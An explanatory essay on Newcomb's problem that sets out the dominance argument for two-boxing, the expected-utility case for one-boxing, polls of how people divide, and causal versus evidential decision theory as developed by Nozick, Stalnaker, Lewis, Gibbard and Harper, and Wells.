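# The dominance argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem

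## Newcomb's problem and its two conflicting arguments

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose given what they believe and want. It involves a choice about two boxes, where the contents of one depend on an earlier prediction of that choice. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised it. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and published it in 1969 in the essay *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Each of the two principles looks like common sense, and they agree in most decisions, but they give opposite answers in Newcomb's problem.

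Martin Gardner introduced the problem to a wide public in July 1973 in his mathematical games column in *Scientific American*. Readers sent so many letters that Gardner asked Nozick to go through them. Gardner printed the result in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), which includes Nozick's short statement of the problem and of the arguments on each side.

### The set-up

You face two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is closed, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You have enormous confidence in this predictor because it has correctly forecast many of your earlier choices and the choices of many other people facing these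 same boxes. You know these rules, and the predictor knows that you know them.

Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of terrestrial psychology and measures the state of your brain before predicting. To keep you from evading prediction, he added that the closed box stays empty if the predictor expects you to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss. In the 1969 version, you cannot see into either box. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the $1,000 box transparent, as many later writers do, which does not change the structure of the problem.

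There are four possible payoffs:

| | Million placed | Million not placed |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Decision theorists call the columns states: mutually exclusive ways the world may be, which together cover all the possibilities.

### The dominance argument

In Nozick's version of the argument, the predictor has already made its prediction and either put the million in the closed box or not, and nothing can change that now. If the million is there, you get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the closed box. If it isn't there, you get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the closed box. In either case you get $1,000 more by taking both, so you should take both.

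One option dominates another when it has a better outcome in every state. Dominance reasoning uses no probabilities. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing in each state, however confident you are that the closed box is full or empty. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, although dominance is a safe guide only when the states relate to the choice in certain ways.

Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University and one of Gardner's correspondents, objected to the opening step. He compared the closed box to an electron in the two-slit experiment. It may be false that the electron went through one slit or the other, and the box, too, may be in no definite state until you open it. Nozick replied by imagining a box with a transparent back and someone behind it who has been looking at the contents for a week before you choose. On Kalelkar's view, this should be a significantly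 different decision problem. It does not seem to be one, so his objection does not defeat the opening step.

### The expected-utility argument

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. If you take both boxes, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so you get only $1,000. If you take only the closed box, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that and put the million in. One-boxers conclude that you should take only the closed box.

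This relies on the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much you value it, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If you value money in proportion to its amount, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 is worth $5. In Leonard Savage's version of the rule, each state of the world has the same probability whichever option you choose. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version lets the probability of a state vary with the option, and this version conflicts with the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem.

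Schmidtz and Wright work it through for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever option you take:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

The two arguments conflict even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 × *p* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* = 0.5005, a cutoff that many of Gardner's one-boxing readers also found. If the predictor is right six times in ten, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing is worth $401,000. At exactly 0.5, where the prediction has no connection with your choice, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, the same margin as in the dominance argument.

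The threshold is so low because one-boxing gives up only a sure $1,000, a thousandth of the million-dollar prize. By this calculation, one-boxing is better whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

"Right 90% of the time" needs some care, as Schmidtz and Wright point out, following the philosopher Isaac Levi. A natural reading is that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box go on to do so. The calculation needs something else, namely the share of one-boxers whom the predictor expected to one-box. The two can come far apart. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom the predictor expects 100 to one-box and 900 to two-box, and suppose it is right about 90% of each group. Then 90 people one-box as expected and another 90 one-box against expectation, so only half of all one-boxers find the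 million. (One-boxing still has much the higher expected utility here, about $500,000 against $13,000.)

The figure of 0.5005 is also correct only if your second half-million is worth as much to you as your first. If it is worth less, the cutoff changes. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree only because they value money differently. Nozick replied that people who disagree about the boxes may make the same choices among ordinary gambles, where a difference in how they value money should show up.

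Two general theories have developed around the two arguments. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should maximise evidential expected utility, the average just computed, in which each outcome is weighted by its probability given that you choose the option. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should maximise causal expected utility, an average over states that your choice cannot influence, each weighted by its probability regardless of what you choose. Both sides can accept that one-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is there. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an experimental paper, they disagree about whether such evidence should count in a decision when the choice does nothing to bring the million about.

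### The objection that two-boxers get only $1,000

Many of Gardner's readers thought the dominance argument was easy to refute. They reasoned that anyone convinced by it will take both boxes, and that the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this. So anyone who follows the argument ends up with $1,000, and two-boxing looks like a failed attempt to outwit the predictor.

Nozick thought this too simple. The two-boxer, he wrote, "does believe he will end up with only $1,000" and nevertheless thinks it best to take both boxes. This reply is good but limited. A two-boxer who expects the closed box to be empty is comparing $1,000 with the nothing he would get by taking that box alone, and correctly predicting the payout does not show that this comparison is mistaken. But two-boxers are still in the awkward position of expecting to be poorer than people they consider irrational. Several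 of them complained about this in their letters without changing their minds.

Other readers tried to keep both arguments. Stephen Weiss of Morgantown, West Virginia, proposed that the expected-utility argument maximises expectation while the dominance argument maximises correct decision. Nozick objected that this does not explain why the correct decision is not the one that maximises expectation. Some people said their choice would depend on timing. If the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to consider the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box, and some hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor, which would presumably foresee the switch.

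Two-boxers made almost no attempt to explain where one-boxers had gone wrong. The exception was William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, who thought that one-boxers compare the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, rather than computing what a given individual would get from each choice. That is a fair description of the $900,000 and the $101,000. Whether it is also a criticism depends on how individuals should work out the probability of each payoff in their own case, which Nozick recognized as the point in dispute.

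Nozick leaned towards two-boxing. He first formulated the position that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when each state is as probable given one option as given the other, a test that Newcomb's problem fails. He then rejected this position because the dominant choice seemed plainly right in parallel cases that fail the same test. By 1974 he was describing his essay as an attempt to explain why Newcomb's case, "although less clear, is still subject to dominance principles". He held the view with little confidence. He warned that one cannot force a decision in a hard case merely by finding a similar easy one, because whatever makes the first case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. He had thought about the problem on and off for five years and published it hoping that somebody else's solution would let him stop. Readers wrote more than 650 pages of letters, but he did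 not think they settled the problem.

### How people divide

Nozick observed in 1969 that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*). Later counts support this only roughly.

Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* trying to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and 22 rejected or evaded the choice. Of those 22, thirteen believed the conditions to be impossible or inconsistent, four argued that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction, and five recommended cheating. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a different tally of 483 one-boxers among 652 respondents. That may cover the whole correspondence, but it counts everyone else as choosing both boxes, even though some readers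 refused to choose. Nozick's count of the 148 letters is probably safer, because he had the letters themselves.

The readers who voted were self-selected and had just seen both arguments set out, and some chose both boxes for reasons other than the dominance argument. Isaac Asimov, for example, would have taken both as a gesture on behalf of free will, "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty".

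Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. Of the 1,071 people who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2% towards one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Most of the rest were undecided or held some other view. Another 714 people, two-fifths of everyone who took the survey, skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with the problem.

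Specialists are much less evenly split. According to a blog post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The post's author, a firm one-boxer, calls them "astonishingly wrong", though a two-boxer could cite the same result as expert support. The sample is small, and the survey result doesn't establish whether studying decision theory persuades people to take both boxes or people already inclined that way take up the subject.

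*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, which covers every poll that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find, reports that non-philosophers split more evenly than philosophers, with a tendency towards one-boxing. Controlled experiments have found larger majorities for one-boxing. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larson found 17 one-boxers among 19 participants. Shafir and Tversky suspected that such participants imagined their choice could affect the earlier prediction, so in 1992 they replaced the mysterious being with a computer program that worked from a database. One-boxing fell to 65% of 40 participants.

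*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* followed this up with two new studies. A majority one-boxed in the first, but a majority two-boxed in the second, which did more to rule out backwards causation. So some one-boxers in the earlier polls may not have objected to dominance reasoning, but only doubted that the contents of the box were beyond their influence. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice could not causally affect the closed box, but they think that being unable to rule out such an effect would be reason enough to take only the closed box.

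## From statewise dominance to causal dominance

Two-boxing has the better outcome in both columns of the payoff table but, as two-boxers agree, that alone does not make it the right choice. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells show why with a case adapted from the philosopher James Joyce, in which the same reasoning leads to an absurd choice.

A filmgoer parks her car. An extortionist tells her that if she pays him $10, her windscreen will be intact when she returns, and that if she doesn't, he will smash it. She has excellent reason to believe him. A new windscreen costs $1,000.

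| | Windscreen whole | Windscreen broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| **Don't pay** | $0 | −$1,000 |

Not paying is $10 better in each column, so it statewise dominates paying. But obviously she should pay, since $10 is much less than $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a more everyday version, in which a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study.

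Spencer and Wells trace the mistake to a confusion about actual value, which is the value of the outcome that would result if an option were chosen. Suppose the filmgoer refuses to pay and returns to a broken windscreen. In the "broken" column, paying has a value of −$1,010, which is worse than what she got. But if she had paid, the windscreen would have been whole and she would have lost only $10. Comparing options within a column assumes that the state would be the same whichever option she chose, which is false here.

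The dominance argument therefore needs a condition on states that excludes the condition of the windscreen and admits the contents of the closed box.

### Redescribing the states

One-boxers can also make the dominance disappear by choosing different columns. The reflections that Gardner printed include a second payoff table for Newcomb's problem, whose states concern the accuracy of the prediction:

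| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

We can also divide the possibilities by whether the predictor is right or wrong. These states are also mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the four payoffs are the same as before. But one-boxing is better if the predictor is right and two-boxing is better if it is wrong, so neither dominates. Whether two-boxing dominates therefore depends on how we divide the possibilities, and a two-boxer has to explain why the division into "million placed" and "million not placed" is the one that counts.

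A one-boxer has a reason to prefer the new columns, because they are probabilistically independent of your choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever option you take, the probability of "predictor right" is 0.9 on either choice, but the probability that the million is there is 0.9 if you one-box and 0.1 if you two-box. For a predictor with accuracy *q*, those last two probabilities are *q* and 1 − *q*, which are equal only when *q* is one half. At any other accuracy, the two sets of columns cannot both be probabilistically independent of your choice.

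Jeffrey's version of expected utility gives the same values with either set of columns, but Savage's version doesn't. If the states are "right" and "wrong", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, Savage's version reproduces the earlier 90% calculation and favours one-boxing. If the states are the possible contents of the box, it favours two-boxing, whatever probabilities you assign to them.

Causal decision theorists reject the "right" and "wrong" columns for the same reason that the filmgoer should reject hers. Suppose the million is in the box. Then the prediction was right if you take one box and wrong if you take both. If the box is empty, the reverse holds. So once the contents are fixed, whether the prediction was right depends on your choice. The causalist needs only this dependence to reject the columns, and need not claim that you *cause* a past forecast to be correct.

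Redescribing the states is legitimate, and in the extortion case it helps. Let the states be "he keeps his word" and "he breaks it", and suppose that his reliability does not depend on whether she pays. Paying then costs $10 if he keeps his word and $1,010 if he breaks it, while not paying costs $1,000 if he keeps his word and nothing if he breaks it. Neither option dominates, and because she trusts him, she pays. These states are better than the original ones because her choice does not affect which of them obtains. A causalist will say that, by the same standard, the original states in Newcomb's problem were the good ones.

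### Nozick's first repair and the man with two possible fathers

The missing condition might be that the states are probabilistically independent of the options, a position Nozick formulated and then rejected. On this position, when the states are not independent, the agent should instead maximise expected utility, using the probabilities of the states conditional on each option. Many of Gardner's readers had much the same idea.

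The rule gives the right answer in the extortion case. The windscreen's condition is not probabilistically independent of payment, so dominance does not apply. If the extortionist is sure to keep his word, the expected value calculated from the conditional probabilities is −$10 for paying and −$1,000 for refusing. The rule also explains why dominance reasoning is harmless in ordinary bets on the weather or a horse. In Newcomb's problem, however, it favors one-boxing, and Nozick gave it up because of cases like this.

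A man knows that his father is either S or T, but not which. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes people in their mid-thirties. S carried only the dominant gene for it, so any child of his will get it. T did not have the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency to behave as scholars do. S had this tendency, while T and the man's mother did not. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball. He would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he will die young.

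To illustrate what the rule recommends, suppose he values a long life at 100 and a short one at 0, and being an academic adds 5 in either case. Suppose also that the probability that S is his father is 0.9 if he chooses scholarship and 0.1 if he chooses baseball.

| | T is his father | S is his father | Value by conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scholarship** | 105 | 5 | 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 5 = 15 |
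| **Baseball** | 100 | 0 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 |

The rule favors baseball by a wide margin. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice may reasonably change his estimate of who his father is, but his parentage was fixed long ago, and becoming a ballplayer does not make him less likely to die. He should do what he prefers and go to graduate school.

The table has the same structure as Newcomb's. Scholarship corresponds to two-boxing, and having T for a father corresponds to finding the million. Nozick concluded that a probabilistic connection between states and options is no reason to abandon dominance unless the options influence which state obtains.

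Nozick conceded a weakness in the example. The man already knows that he would prefer the academic life, and this preference should be about as good a sign of the inherited tendency as the choice itself. Once he has taken it into account, he learns little more about his father by choosing baseball. The states are then roughly independent of his choice, so the rejected rule allows him to go to graduate school. A proper counterexample needs a tendency that shows only in the decision, and that a person who chooses baseball probably lacks, even if he chooses it on exactly these expected-utility grounds. Nozick was not sure how to work out the details coherently. The case is still persuasive about the difference between evidence and influence, but it is a less clean refutation of the rule than it seems.

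The gene case is also not Newcomb's problem, so Nozick's warning about parallel cases applies. He thought that anyone who offers such a parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem is less clear, without the explanation being a reason to decide it differently. At least one difference between the cases could be such a reason. The predictor fills the box because of a belief about your choice, whereas nothing in the gene story refers to the man's choice. Nozick had other examples with more of this self-reference, and still thought it right to follow dominance in them.

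He held one-boxers to the same standard. Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, wrote that Newcomb's problem is equivalent to one in which the human moves first and openly. A. S. Gilbert of the National Research Council of Canada compared it to choosing first, while an observer tries to convey the choice to a mind-reader in the next room. One-boxing is plainly right in both cases, but in both your choice comes before the guess and can affect it. A two-boxer will say that Newcomb's problem lacks this feature.

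Nozick's distinction counted against both of the leading theories of the time. As Nozick read him, Savage allowed dominance reasoning without restriction, which is wrong for the filmgoer. Savage's defenders can reply that one should start with suitable states, but his theory provides no way to determine which states are suitable. Jeffrey used conditional probabilities everywhere, which is wrong for the man with two possible fathers. Jeffrey also thought it a virtue of his theory that it avoided certain notions, but Nozick suspected that those notions were needed to tell the cases apart. Nozick did not supply these notions either. He admitted that he used words like "influence" and "affect" without explaining them, and he expected a careful treatment to show that his general statements were, strictly speaking, incorrect.

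### Causal dominance

Spencer and Wells give a more exact version. Write *V*(*A*, *S*) for the value of the outcome of option *A* in state *S*. Write *A* □→ *S* for the conditional "if I were to choose *A*, *S* would obtain". This is not a backtracking conditional, which would let the past differ in whatever way would have led to the act. Every state must be compatible with every option. Then:

- A state *S* is **causally act-independent** if the chooser knows that she has no causal influence over whether it obtains. Formally, she knows that, for each option *A*, *S* is true if and only if *A* □→ *S* is true.
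- Option *A* **causally dominates** option *B* if there is a set of causally act-independent states such that *V*(*A*, *S*) is greater than *V*(*B*, *S*) for every *S* in the set.

The condition of the windscreen fails this test, because the filmgoer knows that paying affects it. "Predictor right" also fails. If the million is in the closed box and you take only that box, the prediction is right, but it would have been wrong if you had taken both. The identity of the man's father passes, and so do the contents of the closed box.

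Restricting dominance to states that are causally independent of your act fixes the faulty step in the car park example. Whichever of these states obtains would still have obtained if you had chosen differently. So the actual values of both options lie in the same column of the table, and the dominant option has the higher value. You can know this without knowing which column it is.

Spencer and Wells set out the standard argument for two-boxing like this:

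- **(P1)** If one option causally dominates another, it is not rationally permissible to choose the dominated option.
- **(P2)** In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing.
- **(C)** Therefore you are rationally required to take both boxes.

The conclusion follows because there are only two options and P1 rules one out. P2 depends on what you know about the set-up. The participants who suspected that their choice might affect the earlier prediction were in effect doubting P2, and could consistently accept P1. Evidential decision theorists grant P2 but reject P1. Spencer and Wells do too, even though they are two-boxers, because they think P1 has counterexamples in other cases.

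The formal test relies on conditionals rather than on causation directly, and the conditionals don't always match the causal facts. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, criticises a similar definition, on which a state *S* is causally independent of the choice between *A* and *B* exactly when *A* □→ *S* and *B* □→ *S* have the same truth value. Suppose that today is your only chance ever to visit the zoo. The statement "a year ago, I was one year away from going to the zoo" would be true if you went and false if you stayed at home. The definition therefore makes a fact about last year causally dependent on what you do today, which can't be right.

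This shows that the definition is not a good analysis of causation, but it is a weaker objection to the dominance argument. The statement about the zoo is incompatible with staying at home, so it cannot be a state in the sense that Spencer and Wells require, whereas a million dollars being in the box is compatible with either choice. Dorst also argues that when a predictor is right in all nearby possible situations, the box would be empty if you took both boxes. But this argument depends on what to hold fixed when you imagine choosing differently, and the rival theories disagree about that.

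### Removing the conflict with expected utility

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had worked on the logic of conditionals, saw a way to reconcile dominance with expected utility almost as soon as he came across Newcomb's problem. He described it in a letter to David Lewis dated 21 May 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980).

Stalnaker proposed to keep expected utility and change the probabilities in it. Jeffrey weights each outcome by the probability of *S* given *A*. Stalnaker weights it by the probability of the conditional *A* □→ *S*:

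*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*A* □→ *S*) × *V*(*A*, *S*)

The sum runs over all the states. His reason was that deliberation compares what will happen if you do one thing with what would happen if you did another. An act can be evidence for a good state without contributing to it, and "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason for the act. Someone who did so would be acting to change the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

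In Newcomb's problem, your choice makes no difference to the contents of the closed box. The probability that the million would be there if you took one box is therefore the same as the probability that it would be there if you took both, and each is simply your present credence that it is there. Call this credence *p*. Then:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

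Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing whatever *p* is. If you are 90% confident that the million is there, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing. If you are 10% confident, they are $100,000 and $101,000. The evidential calculation for a 90% accurate predictor uses the same two formulas, but with *p* = 0.9 for one-boxing and *p* = 0.1 for two-boxing. The dispute over expected utility in this problem is about whether *p* may differ between the two formulas.

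Stalnaker accepted that your choice is evidence about whether you will get the million. He wrote that you should bet against getting it if you have taken both boxes, and bet the other way if you have taken only one. But he didn't think this gave you a reason to wish you had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed only the fair betting odds.

He also thought the new formula would handle cases in which an act is partly a cause and partly a sign. A man deciding whether to smoke thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. He can't tell whether he has that temperament. Suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer, that half of all people smoke, and that he takes himself to be typical. If smoking is the cause, his risk is 30% if he smokes and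 10% if he doesn't. If the gene is responsible, his risk is 20% either way. Averaging the two hypotheses gives 25% if he were to smoke and 15% if he were not, so the formula counts a difference of ten percentage points against smoking, rather than the twenty in the statistics. Simply dividing cases into those where dominance applies and those where it doesn't can't give this intermediate answer.

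Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). They distinguished an option's value as news, calculated from conditional probabilities, from its power to bring about what you want, calculated from the probabilities of conditionals, and argued that the second is the genuine expected utility. According to Dorst, their treatment of Newcomb's problem gives the four payoffs desirabilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101. The extra $1,000 is therefore worth 10 to someone who would otherwise get nothing, but only 1 to someone who already has the million. If *p* is the probability that the million is in the box, the advantage of two-boxing is 10 − 9*p*, which never falls below 1. The causal calculation therefore favors two-boxing as long as more money is better. It does not require money's value to be proportional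 to its amount, as the one-boxer's cutoff of 0.5005 does.

Stalnaker's formula assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen if you took an option. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how it can fail when there is no such fact. Suppose a bet costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, you may give no credence to "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and none to "if I took the bet, I would lose $100". Both terms in the sum are then zero, so the formula ranks a terrible bet no lower than declining it.

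Lewis's version, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), avoids this. It averages over what he called dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. Where *K* is such a hypothesis,

*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*) × *V*(*A*, *K*)

In the bet, one such hypothesis is that the coin would have an even chance of heads if you took the bet, and the value of taking it is a loss of $99.50, as it should be. Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses. On one, you would get $1,000,000 by taking the closed box and $1,001,000 by taking both. On the other, you would get nothing by taking the closed box and $1,000 by taking both. The hypotheses have probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, so Lewis's formula gives the same values as Stalnaker's. Gallow proves that the two formulas always agree if it is determinate what would result from each option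 and the outcomes settle everything the chooser cares about.

With either formula, dominance and expected utility both recommend two-boxing, so Nozick's two principles no longer conflict. This makes causal decision theory more coherent, but it gives a one-boxer no new reason to accept P1, because the rule that you should maximise causal expected utility entails P1. When the states are causally act-independent, an option's causal expected utility is the sum of *P*(*S*) × *V*(*A*, *S*), with the same weights for every option. If one option has the higher value in every state, it also has the higher sum, so a causally dominated option can never maximise causal expected utility. Anyone who doubts P1 must therefore also doubt the rule, and citing the extra $1,000 in the second line of the calculation only repeats the point in dispute.

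P1 does not in turn entail the rule of maximizing causal expected utility. It applies only when one option causally dominates the other, so you could accept it and reject causal expected utility as a general guide. Two-boxers wanted a dominance argument because it assumes less than the causal rule does. One-boxers typically reject that rule and two-boxers typically reject the evidential one, and Spencer and Wells point out that progress between them requires an argument that appeals to neither.

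## How two-boxers defend the argument

One attempt at such an argument goes back to the box with a transparent back that Nozick imagined in the reflections Gardner printed. Suppose the person looking in from behind is a friend who wants you to be as rich as possible. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, she hopes you will take both boxes, because you will leave with $1,000 more. You can't hear her, but you know she would advise this in either case. She wants what you want and knows everything you know, as well as what is in the box, so it seems perverse to ignore her.

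Even a friend who accepts evidential decision theory would advise you to take both boxes after seeing the contents, because your choice no longer gives the friend evidence about what the boxes contain. So an evidentialist who one-boxes is rejecting advice that she would give in the friend's position.

Evidentialists reply that what the friend sees is correlated with your choice. If you one-box, she is very probably looking at a million dollars, and if you two-box, she is very probably looking at an empty box. Her advice is good for someone who has seen the contents, but you haven't seen them. She would give the same advice in both cases, so you can't learn from it which case you are in.

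The friend's advice also carries authority only if what she knows does not depend on your choice, which is the same restriction that dominance needs. Suppose the student who wonders whether to study had a friend who knew his result and treated it as settled. She would tell him not to bother, which is bad advice because his result depends on whether he studies. Causalists think that causal independence is enough to satisfy the restriction, and evidentialists don't. The spectator makes the dominance argument more vivid, but anyone who rejects P1, the premise that you may not choose a causally dominated option, can ignore her for the same reason.

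### Paying not to look

A one-boxer would also pay to avoid learning what the friend knows. The philosopher Brian Skyrms was among those who discussed this consequence, and Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, describes a case that involves such a payment. You may look inside the closed box for free before you choose, but you must pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether you will one-box or two-box.

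A causalist looks in the opaque box and then takes both boxes, as she would have done anyway. An evidentialist knows that if she looks, she too will take both, whatever she sees. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, looking has an evidential expected value of $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take one box, which has an expected value of $900,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking.

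Refusing to look in the opaque box before choosing violates a principle that I. J. Good defended with a theorem in 1967, that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the cost is negligible. The evidentialist can answer that looking does have a cost. She knows that she will two-box after looking, so the decision to look is evidence that the predictor left the box empty. This answer is consistent by her own standard, but she must accept that it can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars not to find out about something she knows she cannot change. Many two-boxers find that harder to believe than any premise of the dominance argument.

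### The actual-value argument

Two-boxers can also make the argument without spectators, by appealing to the actual value of each option, meaning what it would in fact yield. Since your choice doesn't affect the contents of the closed box, the actual value of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. You know this before you choose, although you don't know whether two-boxing would yield $1,000 or $1,001,000. Two-boxers conclude that you shouldn't one-box, because you know it is the worse option.

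The one-boxer replies that this argument assumes the contents stay fixed when we imagine the other choice. People also use backtracking conditionals, and a one-boxer who has just found the million can say, "If I had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would have left with $1,000." On this reading she has nothing to regret. Whether two-boxing would have yielded more depends on which conditional we use, so the extra $1,000 is not a neutral starting point for the two sides.

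Two-boxers can argue that backtracking conditionals are a bad guide to action. The man with two possible fathers can say that if he were to choose baseball, T would turn out to be his father. That may well be true in the backtracking sense, but it gives him no reason to play baseball. This is a good answer, though it again relies on a parallel case, and a one-boxer may find a relevant difference between that case and Newcomb's problem.

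The dispute is sharpest when the predictor is certain to be right. Some people hold that you are then simply choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Howard Sobel, calls this an oversimplification because a one-boxer, though certain to get the million, would still have done better by taking both boxes. But the case for two-boxing then rests entirely on a claim about leaving with $1,001,000, which nobody does in this version.

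### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers prefer to talk about actual outcomes. Wells imagines two people, Eva and Casey, who face the boxes once a month for many months. Each time, they forget the earlier rounds and believe they will face the choice only once. Eva one-boxes and nearly always makes $1,000,000, while Casey two-boxes and nearly always makes $1,000. Eva may ask why Casey isn't rich if he is so rational.

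One version of this objection is that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that a rational person maximises expected return. Wells points out that the expected return here is the evidential expected utility, so this version assumes EDT. A fairer version is an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives better advice.

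Gibbard and Harper instead argued, and Lewis and Joyce agreed, that the predictor rewards people in advance for being predictably irrational, so it is no surprise that irrational people do well. This reply is coherent, but it depends on one-boxing being irrational, which is the point in dispute.

Causalists can also concede to Eva that CDT itself may recommend cultivating a disposition to one-box if you know you will face the predictor and it has not yet examined you. Doing so will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causalist can hold that acquiring the disposition is rational although the act it later produces is not. A two-boxer who failed to prepare made a mistake earlier, but taking both boxes is still the right choice in the situation that mistake left her in.

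Wells develops Gibbard and Harper's reply without assuming that one-boxing is irrational. In his version of the problem, an observer looked at you yesterday and put the million in the closed box if it judged your eyes to be blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000 each time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is much richer, but not because he decides well, since he leaves $1,000 behind every month. Green could not have done better. The two had unequal opportunities, and Wells thinks the same is true of Eva and Casey. If the predictor works from a brain scan, it gives the million to people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack.

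The cases differ in what each person knows. Blue knows the colour of his eyes, so he learns nothing new about the box from his choice, and even under EDT he should take both. Eva can learn the result of her scan only through her choice. Wells's example shows that one group can be richer than another without choosing better, so we can't infer rationality directly from wealth, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is a mistake.

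The objection also applies to evidentialists. In the version where you may look into the closed box, someone could look and then take only that box, even if it is empty. With the 90% predictor, this person averages $900,000 and pays no fee, so she is richer than the evidentialist who pays not to look. Evidentialists and causalists both consider her behaviour absurd. (Functional decision theorists, who count what a theory's followers earn in its favour, are more sympathetic to leaving the $1,000 behind when the million is visible.) If evidentialists explain her wealth by her good fortune in being predicted to one-box, causalists can explain Eva's in the same way.

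Wells allows that wealth can be a guide to rationality. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and you can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for nothing gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone had the same chance of finding the cheque, so the people who paid are poorer because they chose badly.

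He then adds a predictor and a light to this example to turn the objection against EDT. The predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and you are going to take the box without paying, and leaves the light off if the box holds the invoice and you are going to pay. In the other two cases it tosses a coin to set the light. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

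Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidentialist sees that the light is on. If she pays $3,000 for the box, it must contain the cheque, and her net gain is $3,000. If she takes it without paying, it has a one-in-three chance of holding the invoice, and her expected gain is about $2,667. So she pays. If the light is off, paying means an expected loss of about $3,667 and not paying means a certain loss of $4,000, so she pays then too. Before seeing the light, she foresees that she would pay whatever it showed, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing it and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box without paying and gains $1,000 on average, with the same chance of a cheque.

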